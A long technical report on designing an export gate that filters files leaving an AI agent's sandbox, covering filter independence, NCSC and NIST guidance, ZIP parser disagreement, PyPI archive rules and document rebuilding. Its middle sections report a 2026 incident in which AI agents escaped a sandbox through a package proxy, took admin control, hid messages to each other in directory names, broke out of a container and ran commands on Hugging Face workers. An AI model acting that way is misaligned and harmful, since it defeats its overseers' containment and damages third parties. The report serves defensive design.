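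The safe response to an error is to fail closed, blocking the transfer whenever a check errs, times out or cannot record its result. Zarov and colleagues instead report a failed confinement in the result's metadata without raising an error, because an agent could otherwise disable the confinement on purpose and escape its grade. At an export gate, an agent that crashes a filter stops only its own file, unless the filter is shared, in which case the crash could also hold up other people's work. The controller should therefore start a fresh process for each file, which is easier with the separate processes that enhancement 30 requires.

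Enhancement 8 lets an organisation block, strip, modify or quarantine data after a filter failure, but enhancement 31 forbids transferring content that failed. The way to satisfy both is to treat a repaired file as a new one and send it through the pipeline from the beginning, since the repair may have introduced something the earlier filters would have rejected.

Enhancement 32 covers the program that carries files from one pipeline to the next. NIST wants this program to check the record of the filtering, confirm that the content completed filtering successfully and pass the content on, without doing any filtering itself. Keeping the program this simple makes it easier to verify, which matters because a fault in it could undo every filter before it.

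### When two filters are really one

Suppose each of two filters misses 5% of bad files. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 bad files, one filter would let 500 through and the pair would let 25 through.

Now suppose that both filters use the same library to read spreadsheets, and that faults in the library cause four percentage points of each filter's 5% miss rate. The files behind those four points pass both filters. The filters' other misses are unrelated, so they overlap in only about 0.01% of files. Together the filters miss about 4%, or 401 files. The second filter catches about a fifth of the files that the first one misses, instead of 95%.

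The general formula is short. If each filter misses a share *m* of bad files, and a common cause accounts for *c* of it, the pair misses

*c* + (*m* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*).

If two filters each miss 5% of the files they should catch, and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.25%. If a library they share causes just one of those five points, the pair misses 1.16%, more than four times as much. Both filters miss the 1% caused by the library, and only the remaining 4% is squared, to 0.16%.

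For that reason, NIST defines independence by how the filters are built and run. An independent filter uses "a different code base and supporting libraries" and runs in separate system processes. NIST's example is two JPEG filters that use different vendors' JPEG libraries. Products from different makers can fail this test if both makers bought the same parser, so a buyer should ask each vendor for a list of components. The directorate also recommends using different operating systems and network software, at least for larger and more complex systems.

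Filters with different code are more likely to fail independently, but they can still share mistakes. Two teams can misread the same ambiguous passage in a file format's specification, and both filters will miss a kind of leak that neither was built to detect. The 0.25% figure is therefore unconfirmed until somebody runs both filters on the same bad files and counts how many pass both. Even that count gives only an average over the test set, and a deliberate attacker will look for the files that get through. A second, unrelated filter still makes the attacker's task harder, because the same file has to get past both.

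The second filter also rejects harmless files. If each filter wrongly stops 2% of them and these mistakes are unrelated too, the pair stops almost 4%. At a gate that handles 1,000 harmless files a day, somebody has to review about 40 of them instead of 20.

### The UK's guidance of May 2026

In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now treats cross domain as an approach to understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, rather than as "a single appliance which sits between two networks". Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the central idea as a sequence of functions, often called a pipeline, that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust.

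The idea of growing confidence suits an export gate because it makes the designer state what each stage has established. Collection establishes where the refund sheet came from and that it has stopped changing. Conversion ensures that the sheet holds only values, and verification confirms that every row fits the format. None of these stages shows whether the refunds are correct, so somebody in finance has to check the totals. The end-to-end view also includes controls on either side of the gate, such as keeping card details out of the sandbox and restricting the payment program.

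The new guidance replaces advice that some vendors and buyers still use. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reported the older set of 13 principles, each describing protection against a type of attack. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that there are six new design principles and that NCSC no longer recommends the old ones for new end-to-end architectures. Digital Watch explains that the old principles will remain in NCSC's assurance scheme for the medium term, but NCSC is deprecating the original patterns for importing and exporting data and will replace them with new ones over time.

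The older import pattern was to transform data and then verify it, according to Tutin, who writes for Glasswall, which sells file-rebuilding software. Neither Digital Watch nor Osborne Clarke reports that NCSC has found this technique unsafe, and the Australian guidance recommends the same order. A designer can keep using the technique without citing the old pattern as current UK advice.

The replacement is unfinished. In May, NCSC promised to publish practical guidance and template patterns later, according to Osborne Clarke. techUK's *Cross domain*, the notice for an industry session with NCSC on 1 October, still described the approach as evolving and invited members to help shape the next stages. Until the templates appear, the NIST enhancements are the more practical checklist, because a tester can check their requirements one at a time.

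### Cost, delay and the choice of route

The directorate expects the running costs of a full government guard to significantly exceed the budget for other systems of similar scale. It lists specialist administrators, security-cleared staff and a secure supply chain among the costs that buyers overlook. The functions in the table above are also generally not available in commercial off-the-shelf products, according to the discussion that STIG Viewer reproduces.

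Most companies will therefore build a reduced version, with some official support. The directorate accepts that relaxing a control can improve security overall if the system becomes simpler and still meets the control's intent. NCSC's guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or obtain unknown flaws and combine them, and that would suffer great harm from a breach. A subscription-billing company would not normally count itself among them, but it should reconsider if its sandbox holds a model that can find such flaws, because the capable attacker may then be inside the sandbox. Digital Watch lists AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses among NCSC's reasons for revising the guidance.

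Delay adds up when an agent sends files repeatedly. If the billing agent submits its patch to the test server 30 times and each trip through the gate takes four minutes, it spends two hours waiting. Speeding up the filters would help, but putting a copy of the test server inside the sandbox would help more. The agent can then run its tests there and send out only the finished patch, which the gate checks once. The official test server still has to rerun the tests.

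The full route makes most sense where a bad file could do serious harm and the checks can say something definite about it. Applied to the billing job, this gives four different routes:

- The refund spreadsheet should take the full route, with conversion, two independent filters and strict verification. The payment program can move money on the strength of the sheet, and the format is so narrow that thorough checking is cheap.
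- The PDF report should also go through conversion and verification, since the company has no control over the accountants' viewers. Two filters are easier to justify for the accountants' copy than for one that stays on managers' machines.
- The patch and the ZIP need collection, splitting and type checks, but a longer series of format filters would add little. A harmful line of code can be perfectly valid, so money spent on code review and a confined test server does more good.
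- The closing message needs only a short route that limits its length, restricts its character set and removes live links. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no human reviewer unless the message fails.

One gate can handle all four routes, although the directorate warns that a single system for all of an organisation's transfers may become more complex and harder to vouch for. The company could start with the refund sheet, where the format is simple and a mistake is costly, and give each of the other types its own pipeline later.

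A gate between two sandboxes should apply the rules for the furthest place a file can reach from the receiving sandbox. If the second sandbox can reach the internet and the first cannot, a file sent from the first to the second may be one step from leaving the company. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* calls this a cascaded connection and says designers should look for it. If both sandboxes hold the same data under the same rules and have the same outside connections, a full gate between them adds delay for little benefit.

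## Protecting the inspection system from the files it opens

A filter has to open a file to inspect it, so a hostile file reaches the filter before it reaches anyone else. Programs that read PDFs, office documents and archives are large because the formats are complicated, and a mistake anywhere in such a program may let a malformed file crash it or take control of it. Everfox, which sells guards, warns that a more thorough program for checking uploaded PDFs is also more complex, and that an attacker may find a flaw that gives control of it.

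Taking over a filter is valuable to an attacker because an export gate connects to both sides of the boundary. If the filter has wide permissions, the attacker could approve hostile files, read other people's files, and perhaps get into the company's network.

### The Barracuda email gateways

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that screens mail before it reaches an organisation's mail server. From October 2022, attackers sent attachments that took over the appliance as it scanned them. Barracuda (2023) identified the flaw on 19 May 2023, seven months after the attacks began, in the module that first screens attachments. It patched every appliance the next day and sent a second patch the day after.

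The security company Mandiant investigated the attack for Barracuda. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group spying for China, and reports that almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies. Barracuda estimated that the attack affected about 5% of active appliances (Tech Newsday, *Barracuda asks customers to replace vulnerable Email Security Gateway*, 2023).

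The appliance let text from inside an attachment reach the operating system as part of a command. The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) reports that the command ran with administrator privileges as soon as the appliance scanned the attachment, so nobody needed to open the message. Many of the emails looked like clumsy spam, and Larsen and colleagues think the attackers probably wanted spam filters to flag them or analysts to ignore them. Rejecting such a message after the scan gave no protection, because the command had already run.

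The patches did not remove the intruders. The attackers changed their malware within days and hit victims in at least 16 countries between 22 and 24 May. In June Barracuda told affected customers to replace their appliances. In August the FBI called the patches ineffective and advised customers to remove all the appliances and revoke every credential stored on them. Some customers had managed the appliance with a network administrator's password. *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told them to investigate immediately how those credentials had been used.

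The case proves that a permitted channel can carry an attack to the program that guards it. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen at an export gate, because the appliances accepted mail from anyone on the internet and kept running between messages with the same disk and network access.

### The package proxy at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 incident began at another permitted channel, a package proxy. This is a server that fetches software packages for machines that may not contact the internet themselves. OpenAI ran a product called Artifactory, made by JFrog, for this purpose. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes it as the agents' only permitted network exit, although some of OpenAI's workloads also had a controlled web cache. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

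- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access.
- **26–27 June:** Agents gained administrator's rights over the proxy. A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to a test run and decided that they did not need to stop it.
- **4–6 July:** The agents' traffic brought the proxy down. Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the proxy and blocked the routes they knew about.
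- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran commands on 41 of its production dataset workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets.
- **19–21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, inform Hugging Face and disclose the incident.

OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. An ordinary agent fixing a billing bug is much less likely to behave this way, but the design would still have the same weakness. A sandbox that is allowed to contact only one service depends on that service for its isolation, and these agents could send requests to the proxy and study its replies for weeks.

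They also used the proxy to leave messages for one another, and after the rebuild they wrote the messages into directory names. An export gate that serves several sandboxes could become a covert channel in the same way, so an agent should not be able to see another job's files, quarantine entries or rejection codes.

The escape provides little evidence about how well a file guard resists attack, because the proxy answered requests, had an administrative interface and could reach the internet, and a gate that only collects finished files needs none of these. Two later steps are closer to the attacks a filter faces. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that made a worker return files from its own machine, including credentials, and agents later used another file to run commands there. On 13 July agents took over the proxy, which had processed the contents of a software package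 before checking that they were safe. Hugging Face had also traced the intrusion to a malicious dataset, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Scanner flaws and how fast AI finds them

Cisco's advisories of 1 July and 7 August 2026 list 14 parser flaws, seven each, in ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner that Cisco maintains. The August flaws include some in the parsers for ZIP and PDF, two of the formats in the billing job. Any of the 14 could let a crafted file stop the scanner. If the gate fails closed, meaning that it blocks files it can't scan, this only delays work.

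Cisco rates the flaws as high severity on Windows, where the scanner runs with special privileges, and medium on Linux and Mac, where it does not. Cisco has no evidence that an attacker could run code through the July flaws, but notes that attackers have done so on Windows with similar ones. According to ITPro's *Cisco issues patch for critical vulnerability in open source ClamAV antivirus*, ClamAV had a flaw in 2023 that could have let an attacker run code and was rated 9.8 out of 10.

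AI helped find several of the 2026 flaws. For four of the seven July flaws, Cisco credits either researchers working with Anthropic or its model Claude, or an automated discovery engine at the Chinese company Tencent. The Tencent engine also found one of the seven August flaws. These credits are only a rough measure of AI's role, since a researcher may use AI without mentioning it, and an independent researcher also reported one of the four July flaws.

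Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, against 22 in earlier testing with Claude Opus. This was not a controlled comparison, and the severity of the 271 flaws is unknown. Browsers differ from scanners, but both have to parse hostile files in many formats. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warns that skilled people using AI can now exploit old technical weaknesses quickly and at scale. An attack on an export gate may not need a skilled person, because OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in the proxy by themselves.

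### Comparing the defences

The simplest defence is to run each filter without a network connection, passwords or access to other jobs, since it only needs to read one file and write its result in one place. The Hugging Face worker could disclose production credentials because they were available to the process that opened the dataset. Virus scanners need frequent updates, but a separate program can fetch these and supply them as read-only files. Any feature that sends suspicious samples to the vendor should be turned off, since the samples may contain customer records.

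The next defence is to filter each file in a disposable, isolated process. The gate starts a clean copy of the filter, gives it one file, collects the result and destroys the copy. An intruder then has to break in again for every file, whereas Barracuda's attackers installed programs that kept their access open. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) lists protection against persistent compromise among NCSC's older principles.

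An ordinary process or container shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with everything else on the machine. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get out of a container. Opening each file in its own small virtual machine provides a stronger boundary, and OpenAI now requires this kind of isolation for high-risk code that its models run. A virtual machine takes more memory and a little time to start, which is acceptable for a gate that handles a few hundred files a day.

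Memory-safe parsers solve only part of the problem. A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. Six of July's seven ClamAV flaws were memory errors, which such a language would have made much less dangerous, though a bad file might still have stopped the scanner. But it would not have protected Barracuda, whose faulty code was in Perl, which already manages memory for the programmer. The flaws that let agents run commands on Hugging Face's workers and on the proxy were not memory errors either. In each case the program executed content from a file.

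*Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* (Bratus), guidance from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, recommends describing a data format exactly and generating the parser automatically from that description. This avoids many of the mistakes programmers make when writing parsers by hand. The method suits a refund row with three fixed fields. For PDF, writing the exact description first would be a large job for a company that only wants to release a report.

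None of these measures stops a compromised filter from approving the file that compromised it. A simple verifier at the end of the pipeline can limit the damage, because it reads only the plain output and approves or rejects it independently of the filter. For the refund sheet, a short program could check each row separately, and its small size would give an attacker few ways to compromise it.

Some guards do this check in hardware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes one that the security company Becrypt developed with the UK government. Software first converts a document into simple structured text. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, then checks the text against a fixed format, and software rebuilds the document. A fixed circuit gives a malicious file much less to attack than a general-purpose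 computer does. Glasswall puts the chip's delay at about one microsecond, against 50 for an ordinary processor, though both are too short for someone waiting for a refund sheet to notice. It acknowledges that these chips have trouble with complex formats, so the design still depends on software to simplify the file. Anyone who can reconfigure the chip can change the check, so the connection used to reconfigure it must be unreachable from both networks.

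For the billing company, a small software verifier on its own machine should be enough. The company should first remove the filters' network access and credentials and run each filter in a disposable virtual machine, because those steps work for all four artifacts and against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Patching quickly without breaking a check

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security. It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". But patching can begin only when somebody knows about a flaw. That count cannot start in May, when agents first got out through the proxy, because OpenAI did not report a flaw to JFrog until 6 July. Two days after that report, the agents got out again through a flaw that the rebuild had not closed.

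It would have helped with the kernel flaw. According to Green, that flaw had been public for weeks when OpenAI rebuilt the proxy without patching it.

An update can weaken a check without anyone noticing, which is the argument for delaying it. For example, a new version of a spreadsheet reader might stop reporting hidden sheets, and the gate would release them without an error. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC favours updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems.

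A gate can update different parts on different schedules. The filters contain the complicated parsers, so they should get security updates the same day, after an automatic test on a stored set of good and bad files. The final verifier and the program that controls the pipeline are small and seldom need changing, so their updates can usually wait for full retesting, unless they fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

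Sometimes there is no update to install. On 7 August, exploit code was public for two of the ClamAV flaws, both in the ZIP parser, but Cisco had not yet given version numbers for the fixed releases of its own endpoint products. A gate that relied on one of those products could have temporarily refused ZIP files, but that would also have blocked the refund sheet, because modern spreadsheets are ZIP archives internally. If the scanner was isolated and the gate failed closed, it would have been reasonable to keep scanning and hold only the files that crashed the scanner.

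### Responding to crashes, timeouts and unexpected traffic

A damaged file can crash a filter with no attacker involved, so one crash does not justify stopping the whole gate. An attempted network connection is more suspicious, because an isolated filter has no reason to make one. The table gives workable responses.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A filter crashes or exceeds its time limit | Destroy that copy, quarantine the file and retry it once in a fresh copy |
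| The retry fails, or several files from one sandbox fail | Hold everything from that job until a person has investigated |
| A filter tries to open a connection or read a file it was not given | Stop the filter, pause the job and treat the event as a break-in |
| The verifier rejects output that a filter reported as clean | Stop releasing that file type and check the filter for a bad update or a takeover |

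The time limit should be based on how long the filter normally takes. If refund sheets usually take five seconds, a limit of one minute leaves room for a slow machine.

Staff also need a rule for alerts they cannot explain. In June, OpenAI's responders identified the source of the scanning and let the run continue, and a week later the proxy failed. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Staff running an export gate can follow a stricter rule and pause the export before they investigate, since delaying a refund sheet does little harm.

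If an intruder controlled a filter, the company should rebuild the machine from a clean image rather than just patch it. It should also replace every credential the filter could reach and use the release log to recheck the files that passed through the filter since it was last known to be clean. The company should look for evidence of the intrusion in network records kept elsewhere, because the attackers who broke into Barracuda's appliances hid their traces so well that the FBI warned against relying on scans of the appliance alone. Nobody should investigate by opening the suspect file on an office laptop, which probably has the network access and passwords that the filter lacked.

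## Confirming that a file is what it claims to be

Isolation protects the gate from a hostile file, but a filter is useful only if it reads the file the way the recipient's program will. Both must first identify the file as the same type, and programs determine a file's type in several ways.

The simplest check is to look at the file's extension, such as .pdf. Desktop computers usually use it to choose which program opens a file, but whoever saves the file can pick any extension. Emails and web downloads also carry a declared type, a short label attached by the sender's software. A more reliable check is to read the file's first bytes, because many formats begin with a fixed signature. The most reliable method, and the slowest, is to parse the whole file according to the format's rules, but this exposes the parser to any malicious content in the file.

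A file's signature, the bytes at its start, isn't always enough to identify its type. The refund spreadsheet is internally a ZIP file, so it starts with the same bytes as the archive of test files, as would a Java program packaged as a JAR. Telling them apart requires checking what they contain.

Conflicts between the clues matter because programs rely on different ones. A scanner may identify a file's format from its leading bytes, while the recipient's computer goes by the name and opens the file as another format. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), the New Zealand rules for gateways, lists the extension check, the header check and the format check as separate techniques. An export gate should run all three and refuse a file when the results conflict. Most mismatches will be accidental, and the agent can correct a wrong extension in seconds.

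Some files satisfy the rules of two formats at once. Larson (2025), in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, a report for the Python Software Foundation, explains that programs recognise most formats from the start of a file but ZIP from its end. One tool can therefore treat a file as a program while another treats it as an archive. This has legitimate uses, such as self-extracting archives, but nothing in the billing job needs it. The gate should therefore test each file against every format it knows and refuse any file that matches more than one. A parser that must account for every byte also helps, because it leaves little room for a second format.

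### How 50 ZIP readers compared

Two programs can both recognize a file as a ZIP but read different contents from it. This is parser disagreement, the fault that led Codex to misjudge PowerShell commands. At an export gate, the filter may therefore approve one set of files while the test server unpacks another.

ZIP is prone to this because it dates from 1989, when a large archive might have to span several floppy disks. The format lets a program update or delete a file by adding records at the end of the archive without rewriting the rest. An archive can therefore contain two entries with the same name, or data for a file that its central listing omits. Larson describes archives as a series of instructions to a file system, and different programs carry out those instructions differently.

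*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how widespread the problem is. The paper introduced ZipDiff, a tool that generates unusual archives, gives each one to many readers and compares the results, a method known as differential testing. Tests on 50 readers written in 19 programming languages revealed 14 types of disagreement, ten of them new, in three categories.

They then made sample archives for each type and tried them on every possible pair of readers. In an appendix, You and colleagues report that 1,221 of the 1,225 pairs disagreed on at least one type. These archives were built to cause trouble, so the result does not mean that readers often disagree about ordinary ones. ZipDiff's setup instructions include a plain archive with one text file, which all 50 readers should unpack correctly. But someone who wants to get a file past a gate will not send an ordinary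 archive, so a designer should assume that the gate's reader and the recipient's reader disagree somewhere.

"My ZIP isn't your ZIP" demonstrates five practical consequences of programs reading the same ZIP file differently, including getting past email security gateways and changing what an office document appears to contain. Changing a document's apparent contents could affect the refund sheet, because a reviewer might see one set of figures while the payment program reads another. Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid bounties for the reports, and the work led to public vulnerability numbers for Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot.

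The published fixes make programs stricter about invalid or damaged files. According to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2024), the ZIP reader included with the Go programming language handled some invalid archives differently from most other readers, but has rejected them since versions 1.21.11 and 1.22.4. The office suite LibreOffice could repair a damaged document and then report the wrong signature status for the repaired version. It still repairs documents but now treats every signature in a repaired document as invalid.

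Programs can also disagree about how to read formats other than ZIP. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies differential testing to pickle, a Python format common in AI research, and cites earlier work that compared 15 programs for reading web addresses and found seven main pitfalls. Disagreement about addresses is one more reason to strip live links from the agent's closing message, since a filter might check one destination while the browser opens another.

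### Why the Python Package Index refuses ambiguous archives

Most Python programmers install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. A package usually arrives as a "wheel", which is a ZIP file with a different extension. In 2025, two researchers at Google and Netflix reported that a popular installer called uv unpacked some archives differently from other Python tools, so a malware scanner could have missed a file that uv then installed.

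uv's developers patched it, but PyPI also changed what it accepts. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) announced that the index would reject archives with duplicate names, with listings that do not match each other, with more than one closing record or with extra data at the end. PyPI could instead have picked one interpretation and scanned that. This would have helped only the users whose installers shared the interpretation, and PyPI does not know which installers people use.

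PyPI found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw through its service. Astral's *uv security advisory* also reports no malicious archives on PyPI, though it urges people who use other package stores to check them.

The same announcement also covered RECORD, a file in every wheel that lists the wheel's contents. The packaging rules require installers to check the contents against this list, but Larson found that no popular installer did. PyPI gave publishers six months of warnings and set 1 February 2026 as the date to begin rejecting new wheels whose contents don't match RECORD.

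PyPI has since added invalid file names and duplicate metadata to the grounds for rejection listed in *Archive Formats*, and has said that more checks will follow. A security audit that PyPI (2026) published in April found that the index stores a wheel's descriptive data in two places and gives installers one copy without comparing it with the other. The gap remains, and PyPI marked the finding "accepted for now".

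### Accepting only what a grammar describes

PyPI lists the features it refuses, and someone has to extend the list whenever researchers find another ambiguity. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, instead defines what to accept. According to *A SafeDocs update* (Wyatt, 2020), its central idea is to treat all valid input as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules called a grammar. A program checks the whole input against the grammar before doing anything else with it, and rejects any input that doesn't match completely.

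The verification rules for the refund sheet can be written as a short grammar:

- A row is an account number, a comma, an amount, a comma and a reason code.
- An account number is exactly eight digits.
- An amount is one to three digits, a full stop and two digits.
- A reason code is one of R1, R2, R3, R4 and R5.

The row "00481516,12.50,R2" matches. A row with a fourth field or a note after the code fails, and nobody has to predict what the note might contain.

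A simple grammar also makes the parser easier to trust. *Grammars for Free* (2022) notes that for the most permissive class of languages, nobody can guarantee that a parser will stop on bad input. *Systematic Parsing of X.509* (2018), a study of the certificates that identify websites, describes a narrower class called deterministic context-free languages. Each has an unambiguous grammar, so any string can be read in only one way. Software can generate the parser from the grammar, and the parser's time and memory use grow no faster than the length of the input. The refund row belongs to an even simpler class.

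Checking a file against a grammar at the gate does not control how the recipient's program reads it. All the gate can do is release only files simple enough that different programs will read them the same way. The usual advice is therefore to define a small subset of a complicated format and reject everything outside it.

### What SafeDocs produced for PDF

DARPA tested this approach on real formats in SafeDocs, a research programme that began in 2018. Its teams generated parsers from exact descriptions and also reduced formats to simpler subsets. The main test case was PDF, a difficult format whose specification has about 1,000 pages and refers to more than 70 other documents. DARPA (2023) cites research suggesting that most PDF software follows unofficial standards, which grew out of malformed files that other programs already tolerated.

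By June 2023 the teams had filed 117 clarifying edits to the international PDF standard, and the standards body ISO had approved solutions for 88. They found a significant ambiguity about images placed directly in a page's content, according to the PDF Association's *SafeDocs Phase 3* (2022). They also published a large collection of PDFs for testing and the Arlington PDF Model, the first open, vendor-neutral, machine-readable definition of PDF's data objects.

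A company that uses Arlington does not have to write its own description of PDF from scratch. A filter can use Arlington to check that the standard defines each object in the accountants' report. A report that passes this check can still be unsafe, because the standard permits scripts and attached files. The company still has to choose which parts of PDF to allow, perhaps only text, images and embedded fonts.

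DARPA reports that automation cut the work of producing tests and parsers from three years to one day, but does not describe the comparison. Its *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) promises to "eliminate 80% of data ingest vulnerabilities" but gives no measurement to support this. The 88 approved corrections are better evidence of the benefits, because each removed a passage that two careful programmers could have read differently.

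### Working rules, compared with New Zealand's

For an export gate, this means following a few rules, most of which have a counterpart in the New Zealand guidance. That guidance separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do, and which word applies often depends on the system's classification.

| Matter | New Zealand | Export gate for the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| File types | Must keep a list of allowed types at Confidential and above; should elsewhere | A short list for each job; refuse everything else |
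| Archives | Should unpack them, filter each file inside and limit the resources used | The same, with fixed limits on nesting, file count and expanded size |
| Encrypted content | Should decrypt and inspect it | Refuse it |
| Files that cannot be inspected | Should block them and raise an alert | Always block them |
| Suspicious files | Must hold them until a trusted source other than the originator approves | The same; the agent counts as the originator |
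| Formats that readers interpret differently | Should convert content to another format; no specific rule on disagreement | Write a new file from what the filters read |

The export gate can be stricter about encryption than an agency can, because the agent has no good reason to encrypt anything in this job. An agency may have to carry private messages between people who have good reason to encrypt them.

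The company has to be more lenient about executable content than New Zealand's government is. New Zealand's agencies must keep all executables and active content out of systems classified Confidential or higher, and should block them at every gateway. If the company applied that rule literally, it would block the patch and the test files, which have to run to be useful.

GCSB also recommends scanning with several antivirus engines. This helps little against parser disagreement if the engines all misread an archive in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) describes such a case, in which nearly every common product missed malware inside a malformed ZIP. The gate should check an archive's structure before it relies on any scan, and treat a malformed archive as one it cannot inspect.

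### Checking the ZIP of test files

Say the agent's ZIP contains 120 files: 90 Python files, 28 plain tables and two sample workbooks. It expands 7.5 times, from 4 MB to 30 MB. The company might allow those three file types, up to 500 files, 200 MB of unpacked data and one level of nested archives. Each workbook counts as a nested archive, so the gate would refuse a ZIP hidden inside one.

The 200 MB limit has to apply to the total data unpacked across all levels of nested archives. PyPI rejects archives that expand to more than 50 times their size, a threshold it chose to let data-heavy packages pass. If the gate applied that ratio to each archive separately, a 4 MB file could grow to 200 MB at the first level and 10 GB at the second. The gate should also count bytes as it unpacks them, because the sizes recorded in the archive may be false. Larson mentions 10 MB archives that expand to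 hundreds of terabytes.

The compression ratio matters less here than at PyPI. A package store can do most of its checks without unpacking everything, so the ratio is useful for spotting dangerous archives early. The gate has to unpack every file anyway, and a harmless table of near-identical invoices may shrink a hundredfold. A high ratio should send the ZIP to a reviewer, while the 200 MB limit stops the unpacking.

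The paths in an archive also need checking. An archive can contain links, or names that point outside the folder where the recipient unpacks it, and either may cause a program that doesn't check for them to overwrite other files. Python added a filter against this for tar, an older archive format, but Larson lists four later flaws that let archives bypass it. Test files don't need links, so rejecting all links is safer than trying to separate the good ones from the bad.

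The gate then reads the ZIP with two unrelated readers and compares the names and hashes of all 120 files. If the results differ, the ZIP goes to quarantine, because nobody can tell which version the agent meant to send. If they match and every file passes its own filters, the gate writes a new ZIP with one entry per file and discards the original, so the test server receives only what the filters checked. The company could also run the test server's own reader at the gate. Both would then read the ZIP the same way as long as their versions matched, but other recipients may use different software.

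It would be simpler still for the agent to leave the 120 files in a folder for the gate to collect and zip. That removes any ambiguity in the outer archive, but the two workbooks are themselves ZIPs that the agent wrote, so the gate would need to rebuild them as spreadsheets.

### How many good files the rules would stop

Before PyPI imposed its rules, it checked the 15,000 most downloaded packages, of which 13,468 publish wheels. It found problems in eight of these, or 0.06%. Four had files missing from RECORD, two had a mismatch between RECORD and the ZIP's headers, and two contained duplicate files. At that rate, a gate that handles 1,000 harmless ZIPs a day would wrongly refuse about four a week.

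The real number could be higher, since the makers of popular packages mostly use well-tested tools, while an agent may write its own packing script. PyPI also knew of more faulty archives among less popular packages. Other strict readers are less compatible too. Larson reports that one reader had the fewest disagreements in the ZipDiff tests because it rejected archives that others accept.

A naive rule would do far more damage with PDFs. The PDF Association reported in 2024 that 20% of existing files contain features newer than the version they state. A gate that refused every such mismatch would block all of these files, most of them presumably harmless. The gate should check which features a PDF uses and give little weight to the version number. Where legitimate files break the official rules this often, writing a clean copy is also more practical than refusing the original.

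The company has an advantage over PyPI because it supplies the software in the sandbox. It can install one program for making ZIPs and one for making PDFs, confirm that their output passes the checks, and tell the agent to use them. It can also give the agent the format rules in advance because, unlike a search for secrets, a rule that each name may appear only once works just as well when everyone knows it.

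Some good files will still fail the checks, and New Zealand's guidance recommends a formal process for exceptions. If an archive fails, the reviewer should normally ask the agent to repack it rather than change the rule. If the same fault keeps appearing, the company should check the packing tool first. Before adding a rule, the company can test it on past releases to count the good files it would have stopped, much as PyPI did with its most popular packages.

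## Rebuilding documents, spreadsheets and images

Comparing the output of two readers works for a ZIP, which is little more than a list of files. PDFs and workbooks have far more features. Two readers can extract the same text from a report and both miss a script that the recipient's viewer runs. Guards therefore tend to rebuild such files. A filter extracts the content, discards the original and writes a new file, so the recipient never opens the one the agent wrote.

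Rebuilding a file removes whatever a policy does not allow, whether or not it is harmful, as a CISA official explained in TechTarget's *CISA aims to reduce email threats with serial CDR prototype* (2023). A malware scanner, by contrast, has to recognise an attack before it can stop it. Rebuilding is therefore useful against an agent, which can write a new macro in seconds, before any scanner has a signature for it. An NSA note, *The Microsoft Office Isolated Conversion Environment (MOICE) and File Block Functionality*, covers an early form of rebuilding for Office 2003, in which Microsoft's software converted older documents in isolation.

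The drawback of rebuilding is that it alters every file, while a scanner leaves the harmless ones alone. More drastic rebuilding loses more of what the recipient needs, so the gate should rebuild each file only as drastically as the hidden parts of its format require.

### Where hidden data and active content sit

The NSA's *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008) lists eleven places to check before publishing a PDF. The Acrobat menus it describes have since changed, but most of those places still exist in the PDF format.

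| Place in a PDF | What it can hold | NSA's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, software, dates, camera details of a picture | Remove |
| Attachments and embedded media | Whole files; sound or video behind an invisible icon | Remove |
| Scripts | Code that runs when someone opens, prints, saves or closes the file | Remove |
| Layers | Content that is switched off | Flatten into one layer |
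| Search index | Words from earlier versions | Remove |
| Form data | Stored entries and details of where the form sends them | Flatten |
| Review comments | Opinions and unapproved remarks | Remove |
| Update data | Text that a later edit replaced | Regenerate the file |
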